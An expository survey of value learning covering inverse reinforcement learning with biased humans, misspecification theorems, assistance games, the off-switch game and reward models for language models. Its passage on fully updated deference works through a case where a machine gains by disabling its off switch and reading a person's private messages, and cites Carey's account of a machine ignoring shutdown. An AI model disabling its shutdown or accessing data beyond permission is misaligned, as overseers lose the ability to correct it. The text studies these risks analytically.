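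When Alice finished the paper, the Optimal learner's estimate of R returned to roughly its starting point. An optimal planner would not begin on the last day, so the learner attributed her choices on all nine days to noise, and random choices carry almost no information about what someone wants. An assistant that relied on this learner might have cancelled the paper on day six.

The Possibly Discounting learner did better because its designers had included the bias that Alice has. A different bias could have misled it too.

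### Doughnuts on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a learner that allows for both hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. It models many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount and how randomly they choose. It uses Bayes' theorem to infer which of them would be likely to behave like the observed person.

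The learner distinguishes naive hyperbolic discounters, who expect to stick to their present plan, from sophisticated ones, who foresee that they will be tempted to abandon it.

On one map, someone looking for lunch can choose a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a doughnut shop. The direct route to the café passes one of the branches. Suppose *k* is 1, a doughnut is worth 10, and the café's meal is worth 20 but comes three steps later. Four steps from the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10/5 = 2 and the meal 20/8 = 2.5, so the person sets off for the café. One step from the shop, the doughnut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the meal only 20/5 = 4. A naive person stops for a doughnut, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

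With these numbers, the naive person's behaviour makes sense only if the meal is worth between 16 and 25. If it were worth less, they would have wanted a doughnut from the start, and if it were worth more, they would have walked past the doughnut shop. A learner can infer this range from one short walk if its hypotheses include naive people. A learner that assumes optimal planning has to treat the walk as noise, because someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone to the branch nearer the start.

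False beliefs add more possible explanations for a person's choice. If the noodle shop is closed, the person on the longer route may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw one of the two routes, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without having seen earlier trips. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the learner's three most probable explanations matched theirs.

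In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts on two trips and the vegetarian café on one. The learner gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, because its model of temptation explained all three trips. A learner without that model infers a preference for doughnuts. Of the 50 people, 54% judged that the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the learner, but it suggests that people don't simply count choices.

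Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, since the judges could share a mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority. Their learner also makes the normative assumption that a person's undiscounted utilities are their real preferences and that the pull of a nearby doughnut is a bias. Most people would accept this assumption for a smoker who wants to quit, but fewer would accept it for someone who enjoys an unplanned doughnut.

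### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Adding biases one at a time will never give a complete model of a person, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward function becomes useless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) answers this question exactly for the standard models.

In their analysis, the learner's model of the person's planner is *f*, but the real planner is *g*. Given unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function that satisfies

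f(R_learned) = g(R_true)

The model *f* is robust to *g* if every R_learned that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R_true. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies in a given environment, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann model is fairly robust by the weaker standard. It still works for any process that might choose any action in any state but is most likely to choose the best one. By the stronger standard, it is robust only to a wrong value of β, which changes just the scale of the rewards.

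Suppose cake is worth 10 to someone, pie 9 and salad 0. They choose their favourite 60% of the time, their second choice 30% and their third choice 10%, however large the gaps in value are. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 correctly ranks cake first, but it infers from the frequencies that cake is worth only 1.8 more than salad, and pie 1.1 more. If it had to choose for them between a certain pie and a 75% chance of cake with salad otherwise, it would take the gamble, because it values the gamble at 1.3 and the pie at 1.1. The person would rather have the pie, which is worth 9 to them, while the gamble is worth 7.5.

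The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. It predicts the same behaviour for all reward functions with the same optimal policies. So if a person's behaviour differs from what the model predicts for their true reward function, the learner can explain it only with a reward function that has different optimal policies.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the best policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must match |
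|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | Not reliable even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as every action has some chance and the best is likeliest | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe simply | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Any of these, with a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities | None | None |

These results support using the Boltzmann model rather than assuming optimality, but they don't cover procrastination. On each of the first eight days, Alice's most likely action was to relax, even though writing the paper was better by her undiscounted values.

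### A wrong discount factor or a wrong map

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because designers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a student gets a reward of −89.5 for studying for an exam, 100 for passing it one step later, and 0 for staying at home. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, studying is worth −89.5 + 90 = 0.5, so it is better than staying at home. But the student is slightly too impatient and acts as if γ were 0.89. Studying then seems to be worth −0.5, and the student usually stays at home. A learner that assumes a γ of 0.9 could explain this by inferring a reward of −90.5 for studying. It would then recommend staying at home.

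The general proof uses reward shaping. For any number *x*, adding 0.9*x* to the reward for one step and subtracting *x* from the reward for the next is safe shaping when γ is 0.9. A learner that assumes 0.9 therefore can't detect the change. If γ is actually 0.89, the change adds 0.01*x* to the value of taking the two steps, and a large enough *x* makes this outweigh all other rewards. However close two different discount factors are, some pair of reward functions looks identical under one but ranks policies differently under the other.

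Transition probabilities allow a similar trick when the reward depends on where a step ends. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to move in any direction, it goes straight, veers diagonally left, or veers diagonally right, each with probability 1/3. Here are two reward functions that fit their description.

| Actual movement | Reward function A | Reward function B |
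|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both reward functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so the agent behaves the same way whichever reward function it has. On a dry floor the agent never veers, so A rewards going right and B rewards going left. A learner that wrongly believes the floor is dry may infer A when the agent's reward function is B.

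Skalse and Abate's 2023 theorems require an exact match, so even a trivial difference in the ranking counts as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they used a measure of distance between reward functions and found that, contrary to their expectation, a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function.

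To compare two reward functions, their measure first removes from each any part that has no effect on how it ranks policies, such as shaping. It then scales what is left of each to a standard length and takes half the distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the learned reward function is within 0.5 of the true one is very weak. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can't guarantee a distance of less than 0.5, however small the error.

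The Boltzmann model is also sensitive to small errors in the observed behaviour. With a β of 1, someone who chooses cake over salad 50.1% of the time gets 0.004 more reward from cake, and someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time gets 0.004 less. These two people have opposite preferences, but telling them apart reliably would take hundreds of thousands of meals. Excluding reward functions with very small numbers doesn't help, because adding 100 to both rewards makes the numbers large without affecting anyone's choices.

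This example also shows a weakness of the measure. Someone who is nearly indifferent loses almost nothing when a machine gets their preference backwards, but the measure assigns this error the maximum distance of 1 because it rescales every reward function to the same length. Skalse and Abate have a good reason for rescaling, since doubling every reward doesn't change what the person should do.

### More encouraging results

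Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also proved a worst-case theorem. When actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, they can construct a hypothetical person for any set of observed actions who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to occur in practice, because the person's bias has to apply to tiny intervals around exactly the actions in the data.

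Their main result is an upper limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, using a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. The number *c* measures how strongly the choice probabilities respond to the reward. If this limit holds, a better model of people guarantees a smaller maximum error.

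Suppose the model predicts that someone with a certain reward function will choose cake over salad 70% of the time, but a bias raises the actual rate to 73%. D is then 0.0022. With β at 1, the true difference in value between the desserts is 0.85, and the learner infers 0.99, so the squared error is 0.022. If the learner knows that the difference is at most 1, *c* is about 0.2 and the limit is also 0.022.

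The limit is much weaker if people may have strong preferences. If the difference in value could be as large as 10, someone might choose the same dessert almost every time, and their choices would hardly respond to a change in its value. Then *c* falls to about 0.00005, and the limit rises to nearly 100.

The result also requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues show that the condition can fail even on a nine-square grid, where going up is the best move if the unknown reward is low or high, but not if it is in between.

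For a wrong discount factor, they prove that D is at most proportional to the gap between the true and assumed values. But the constant of proportionality is so large that, with five possible actions, rewards of up to 4 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the bound guarantees only that D is below about 670. Their optimism therefore depends more on their experiments than on this bound.

In one set of experiments, a simulated agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or risk falling into lava to reach a more valuable goal. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, and others were too impatient. In another set, the agent had to land a spacecraft in the video game Lunar Lander, and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Some agents misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. In all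 these tests, small errors in the model of the agent led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The people tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The learner began with a model of near-optimal flying, and the researchers gradually mixed in more of the human policy. Its estimate of the landing pad's position improved as they did, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model could make the estimate very inaccurate.

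This is useful evidence, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers already had the human policy, so they knew which way to adjust the model. Someone trying to improve a model of how people choose careers has neither advantage. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in inverse reinforcement learning, and do not establish how often log-concavity holds.

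### Rare errors and typical errors

The theorems are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask whether a learner can go badly wrong for any reward function, while Hong and colleagues bound the expected error for a restricted class of people and rewards.

The exam example shows how both can be right. Suppose the learner knows that passing is worth 100, and that the effort of studying, on the same scale, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A learner that assumes a γ of 0.9 for someone who acts on 0.89 will overestimate the effort by 1. This changes its recommendation only if the true effort is between 89 and 90, which has a 1% chance. Even then, the person loses at most 1. A worst-case analysis still counts the learner as unreliable, because one bad case is enough.

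The learner does well here because it already knows most of the reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that such knowledge can help. If the true reward function has a 95% chance of belonging to some set, and the learner picks only from that set, any guarantee that holds throughout the set holds with at least 95% probability. The hard part is choosing a set that doesn't exclude what the person wants.

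An average is also a poor guide to situations unlike those in the data. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward rather than the harm it causes, because in some environments a small error can cause a large loss. A powerful planner makes this more likely, as in the railway junction example. The average-case results are therefore more reassuring for a driving assistant on familiar roads than for a machine that can change much of the world.

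### Learning the biases from data

Designers wouldn't have to specify people's biases if a learner could infer them. According to Hong and colleagues, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed learning these biases from demonstrations of many similar tasks, but concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Adding more tasks isn't enough, because a planner that reverses every preference fits them all equally well. If the learner is given people's preferences in some of the tasks, it can infer their biases there and use them to interpret behavior in the rest. This requires the biases to stay the same across tasks.

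Hong and colleagues report that Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan (2021) found that a learner that knows what type of irrationality a person has can sometimes infer more about that person's reward function than it could if the person acted optimally.

Suppose people can take a reward of 1 now or wait a step for a reward of either 2 or 5. Someone perfectly patient waits in both cases, so a learner can't tell from their choice how much the later reward is worth. Someone who multiplies later rewards by 0.3 values them at 0.6 or 1.5, so they wait only for the 5. A learner whose model includes this discounting can tell the two cases apart. If the learner instead assumes perfect patience, it will wrongly infer that the later reward is worth less than 1 when the person turns down the 2.

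Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that most models of bias also assume a person's policy stays the same over time. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) drops that assumption. In its example, an observer watches a friend try several slot machines and works out how good the friend thinks each one is. The friend's choices depend on these beliefs, which may be wrong. The observer estimates how likely the friend is to choose each machine, then calculates the beliefs that would produce those probabilities.

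Petriconi and colleagues tested what happens when the observer uses the wrong formula for this calculation. In 100 simulations with four machines, the observer's errors stayed bounded but were not zero. The observer made estimates only for rounds in which the chosen machine and the most-used machine each had at least a 40% chance of being picked. Once the friend has settled on a favourite, a small error in the estimated probabilities can become a large error in the beliefs.

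### Combining demonstrations with other feedback

Other kinds of feedback may correct a learner's mistakes about demonstrations. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with ratings, signals to stop, and comparisons between two attempts. The learner uses a separate model of how people produce each type of feedback, and looks for one reward function that accounts for all of it.

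The researchers then gave the learner false assumptions about the feedback. In separate tests, the comparisons, demonstrations or ratings were noisier than the learner assumed, or the simulated person was either more or less ready to press stop. In two grid environments, a learner that used all four types of feedback kept at least 90% of its usual score when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were faulty. Learners that relied on a single faulty type did much worse, and one kept only 10%.

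Faulty demonstrations were the exception, reducing the combined learner's score to between 38% and 50% of its usual level, about as low as when all four types were faulty. They had this effect even though the learner had only one demonstration in each environment, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals.

This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong β only changes the scale of the rewards, because the theorem applies to a learner that has seen a person's whole policy. With a single demonstration, a learner that assumes too little noise will treat a random slip as strong evidence about what the person wants. The scale also matters when the same reward function has to account for both ratings and comparisons.

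Villin and colleagues have a more reassuring result. If a person who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task demonstrates it in several environments, the reward function that the learner infers works about as well in new environments as the person would. The result requires the person's behaviour in every environment to match a single reward function close to the true one. Alice's behaviour doesn't, because she acts as if the paper were worthless for eight days and valuable on the ninth.

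Baur and colleagues simulated all their feedback. They varied the noise and the readiness to stop but did not add psychological biases. Random errors in different kinds of feedback tend to cancel out, but a bias such as impatience could skew a person's demonstrations, comparisons and ratings in the same direction. Combining them would then make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

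## Machines that stay uncertain about the objective

The learners described so far watch a person, settle on a reward function and pass it to a planner. If that reward function is wrong, the planner has no reason to question it. Stuart Russell proposes a machine that keeps treating the objective as unknown while it acts. His book *Human Compatible* bases the design on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
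2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell counts commands, requests, permissions and even doing nothing as behaviour. The standard model is then a special case that suits tasks like chess where people can state the whole objective correctly.

### The assistance game

Russell and three colleagues formalised this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions and θ, a description of what the person wants. The person knows θ. The machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Both try to maximise the expected discounted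 sum of the shared reward.

In ordinary IRL, the person acts as if nobody were watching, but in an assistance game they have a reason to teach the machine. Suppose someone likes either jam or Marmite on toast, with equal probability. The right spread is worth 4 to them and the wrong one 0. On the first day they make their own breakfast, and can have either toast or pancakes, which are worth 5 whichever spread they like. For the next ten days, a machine makes them toast.

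A person who ignores the machine has pancakes. The machine learns nothing and guesses the spread, so the expected total is 5 + 10 × 2 = 25. A person who thinks ahead has toast with jam, which is worth slightly less that morning but brings the total to 4 + 10 × 4 = 44.

Teaching can also cause misunderstandings. A machine that assumes every breakfast is meant to teach it something might take the pancakes as a sign that the person doesn't care about spreads. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mismatches in games where the person and the machine share a reward. In the first, the person teaches but the machine takes their behaviour literally, and in the second, the machine expects teaching but the person isn't teaching. The paper proves that the first pair does better.

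### When uncertainty averages out

Uncertainty about the objective doesn't always change what a machine does. Suppose a machine orders someone's dessert for ten days. The person likes cake with probability 0.6 and salad with probability 0.4. The right dessert is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the machine gets no feedback. Its best plan is to order cake every day, for an expected total of 6. A machine with a fixed reward of 0.6 for cake and 0.4 for salad would do the same.

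If the machine can ask on the first day, and the interruption subtracts 0.5 from the total, asking raises the expected total to 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The machine with fixed rewards would still order cake without asking, because no answer could change its objective. Russell makes the general point that a designer can replace an uncertain objective with its average only if no more evidence about the true objective can arrive.

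### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

In the off-switch game, a machine considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means telling a person what it plans and letting them allow the action or press the switch.

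Suppose the machine believes that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4.

| Machine's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never does worse by deferring to a rational person than by acting without asking or switching itself off, because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

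People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

With an error rate of 10%, this is 4.9, still far better than acting at once. Above about 44%, it falls below the 1.2 that the machine would get by acting at once.

The more confident the machine is, the fewer errors it will tolerate.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Error rate above which it acts without deferring |
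|---|---|
| 60% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.12% |
| 100% | 0% |

A machine that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and loses something if there is any chance of a mistake.

Sometimes the machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car's objective is clear, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. For an adult, only the value of *e* in the calculation changes, and that value comes from the machine's model of the human planner. If the machine wrongly models a competent adult as a toddler, it will ignore an order it should obey.

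Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, following the Boltzmann formula. With β at 0.1, this person would allow the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 23% of the time, so deferring would be worth 3.3. For a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive the advantage of deferring over the next best option:

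σ² × (how fast the chance of permission rises with the action's value, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

If the person decides by tossing a coin, the decision carries no information about what they want. The chance of permission doesn't depend on the action's value, so the first term is 0. The second term is half of |μ|, which is what the machine loses by letting the coin overrule it.

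Since σ² multiplies the first term, a designer could encourage deference by making the machine less certain. But in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it less certain than that reduced its value to people, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### A written reward as evidence

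People do write reward functions, and a machine can learn from them without taking them literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, treats a written reward function as an observation about the intended one. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

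Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, and the designer never thinks about it. Since lava's reward can't affect behaviour in training, the number the designer wrote for it is no evidence of what they want.

Suppose the written reward is 0 for crossing lava and −2 for going around it, but the true reward for crossing is equally likely to be −20, 0 or +20. A robot that takes the written reward literally will cross the lava, and so will one that averages over the possible values, since their average is also 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions. The worst result is −20 through the lava and −2 around it, so the robot goes around. In their simulations, this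 kind of robot entered lava far less often than a literal one.

A robot this cautious would also walk around a harmless new carpet. Asking a person is better when one is available. The method also requires a written reward that worked reasonably well in training, which the experts in Booth and colleagues' study often failed to produce. Lowering β allows for such mistakes but makes the written reward weaker evidence about everything.

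### When the machine has finished learning

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that uncertainty makes a machine defer to people only while they have something to teach it. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it averages over any remaining uncertainty, as the machine ordering dessert without feedback did, and maximises that average even if people object. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

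The machine may stop deferring long before it has finished learning. Suppose that, in the off-switch example, the person errs 10% of the time, and the machine could read their old messages, which would reveal with 95% accuracy whether the action is good. Deferring is worth 4.9. Disabling the switch, reading the messages and then deciding is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 12 = 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the person's decision the only source of information, and that a machine with other sources might disable its switch first and learn afterwards.

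A defender can reply that a well-informed machine ought to behave this way. If it really does know better than the person, overruling them gives them more of what they want, as with the toddler in the car. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake, and that mistake may be in the model the machine uses to judge that it knows better.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) describes cases where a programming error in the machine's set of possible reward functions removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the programmers forget to include any reward function under which the action does harm. The machine is then certain that the action is good. Bayes' theorem never raises a probability of zero, so if the person reaches for the switch, the machine treats this as the person's mistake. Carey argues that shutdown should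 depend on weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, carefully checked part of the system works, rather than on the whole prior being right.

This is a serious objection because every known model of human choice is wrong to some degree. Off-switch calculations show that a machine with a good model will defer when it should, but they don't show this for a machine with a bad model. A person pressing the switch may be the first sign that the model is bad.

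### When obedience helps

A machine whose model might be wrong could be made to obey every order, but this can make it serve people less well. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows each order literally.

Suppose someone always prefers one of two desserts but orders it only 70% of the time. An obedient robot serves that dessert 70% of the time. A robot that has seen 11 orders and serves whichever dessert the person ordered more often has a 92% chance of being right.

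This advantage depends on the robot's model. Suppose the person wants salad on hot days and cake on cold ones, and half the days are hot. If the robot's model leaves out the weather, it will settle on one dish and be right half the time, while the obedient robot is still right 70% of the time. Milli and colleagues found that performance also suffers when the robot misjudges how rational the person is. They recommend that robots sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience.

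### Reasoning about ends

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) object that Russell's machine works out what people want and how to provide it, but never evaluates whether those ends are worth pursuing. If people want something pointless, the machine will pursue it with great skill. Wright and Sparks think a truly intelligent machine should respond to reasons for and against an end. They agree that uncertainty about ends is essential but consider its role in Russell's account ad hoc. In their view, a machine that reflects on what is good would have an obvious reason to be uncertain.

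Russell recognises part of the problem and lists the preferences of evil people among the open questions. Still, a machine that judges ends needs a standard, and specifying that standard is at least as hard as specifying what people want. The machine could also become confident in a mistaken moral view, and it would then have no more reason to defer than any other confident machine. Wright and Sparks propose a direction for research and leave these difficulties open.

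### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, mostly with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackled a much larger one in Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to a shared reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

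If the designers fix a model of how the person behaves, the assistant's task becomes a planning problem with hidden information, which is very hard to solve in the worst case. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced an assistant that built none of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think the assistant learned to do very little because most of its early attempts to place blocks were wrong.

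Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The assistant was tested with a simulated person on houses that were not in its training data. It built 27% of the house and reduced the person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158.

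The assistant can only train against a model of a person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two were built on the assumption that people choose nearly optimally, including one that approximates Boltzmann choice. Three were trained to imitate the recorded behavior of five people, and three combined imitation with planning. The table compares four of the models with real people.

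| Model of the person | Error in predicting real people's actions (lower is better) | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann | 12.2 | 99% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The near-optimal models built much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. Assistants trained with these models did worst when paired with other models of people, while the combined models generally produced the best assistants. This fits the earlier results on misspecified models. An assistant can stay uncertain about the goal and still be unhelpful if it misunderstands how people pursue goals.

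Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with an AI assistant trained to imitate human helpers. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the human expert 4.0 and the imitating assistant 1.7. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Several participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it would remove the rest of the extra blocks.

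This is good evidence that machines can solve large assistance games well enough to help real people. But the study was small, and the game suited the theory unusually well. Everyone had a complete, fixed blueprint, and the reward function correctly measured how far the house was from it. A person choosing a career has no such blueprint for the machine to infer.

### People who can't compare the options

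Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch game to people with incomplete preferences. In their example, an employee of an online shop must decide whether to refund a customer. An AI assistant learns from the employee's past choices and may recommend something different. It can carry out its recommendation, leave the employee's decision alone, or defer.

In 1,000 simulations, the assistant learned from 30 comparisons, some of them mistaken. One version kept only its best estimate of the person's utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. Three others tracked their uncertainty in different ways, and all sometimes deferred.

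A machine that is uncertain about the objective may not defer even to a perfectly rational person if her preferences are incomplete. If the machine makes the employee choose between two refunds she can't rank, her changing answers will look like mistakes, as can happen when people have to pick between a chatbot's answers. Letting her say that she can't compare the refunds keeps the machine from mistaking her incomplete preferences for errors.

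A machine may not defer even to a rational person if consulting them has a downside. If the machine is certain of their preferences, it will then always act alone, because it already has the answer they would give. The guarantee of deference can also fail if the person and the machine share preferences but hold different beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues accept this objection, which they credit to Garber and colleagues, and leave it for future work.

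### People who can't easily judge a proposal

The off-switch game also assumes that the person can tell whether the proposed action is good. A programmer who receives a rewrite of 40 files may reject it because it would take too long to check. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models this by making acceptance depend on the improvement a proposal offers minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change.

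Suppose a change of size *d* improves the program by *d*, the penalty is 0.5*d*², and the programmer accepts with Boltzmann probability at β = 1.

| Size of change | Improvement | Penalty | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% |

An assistant that mistakes rejection for dislike will conclude that the programmer doesn't want the larger improvements. Zhu and colleagues' assistant instead tries to learn both what the person wants and how hard they find it to judge changes. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about this difficulty is one the person will probably reject. In this example, that proposal is a change of size about 3. The assistant would learn little from a very small change, because the penalty hardly matters, or from a very large one, because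 rejection is almost certain.

The assistant looks two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each possible answer. In one simulated task, it had five proposals to guide a user along a shared path and then down the one branch, out of four, that the user wanted. When proposals were hard to judge, it succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that learned about the same user but planned only one proposal ahead. An assistant that knew the user's preferences and limits from the start succeeded in 99%. When proposals were easy to judge, the new method brought no gain.

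A second task showed that the benefit came from anticipating what the assistant would learn. The full method succeeded in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for an assistant that also looked two steps ahead but ignored how the first answer would change its beliefs.

All the users in these tests were simulated, and they decided whether to accept proposals using the same formula the assistant used to interpret their decisions. Real programmers may reject a change because they distrust its author or are about to go to lunch, and an assistant using this formula would treat those rejections as judgments of the change itself.

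## How language models get their objectives

Developers build today's chatbots by training a language model, a large neural network that produces text, rather than by setting up an assistance game. The training has several stages, each with its own objective, and the standard model fits some stages much better than others.

### Predicting text

The first and usually longest stage of training teaches the network to predict text. Given part of a document, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that came next.

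Suppose that in the training data "a cup of" continues with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%. The average loss is lowest when the network gives tea a probability of 0.6 and coffee 0.4. This objective specifies exactly what training minimises, but it isn't a preference for either drink.

Pretraining gives the network a policy for continuing any text roughly as its author would. Given half of a forum post full of bad medical advice, the network will probably write more bad advice. It can also continue the words of a character who is planning a robbery, but that goal belongs to the character and does not carry over to the next document.

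Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that depend directly on an agent's actions, such as imitation, from objectives that depend on outcomes. They argue that the great promise of superintelligent machines depends on the second kind, because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Imitation doesn't allow this, so developers add later stages that score what the network writes.

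### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula

Few people can give an essay a meaningful score out of 100, but most can say which of two essays they prefer. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a second network that reads a question and an answer and returns a number, *r*. They usually assume that the numbers are related to the choices by a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

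P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the Boltzmann formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with two options and β set to 1. Training a reward model is therefore a form of value learning that relies on the same behavioural model.

If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the reward model should score A about 1 higher than B. If they also choose B over C 73% of the time, A should score about 2 higher than C, and the formula that converts score differences into choice probabilities predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time. If they actually do so 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three percentages.

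The formula also treats disagreement between people as noise. Suppose 60% of people strongly prefer a blunt answer and 40% strongly prefer a gentle one. The blunt answer scores 0.41 higher, just as it would if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose it 60% of the time. A system that maximises this score will give everybody the blunt answer.

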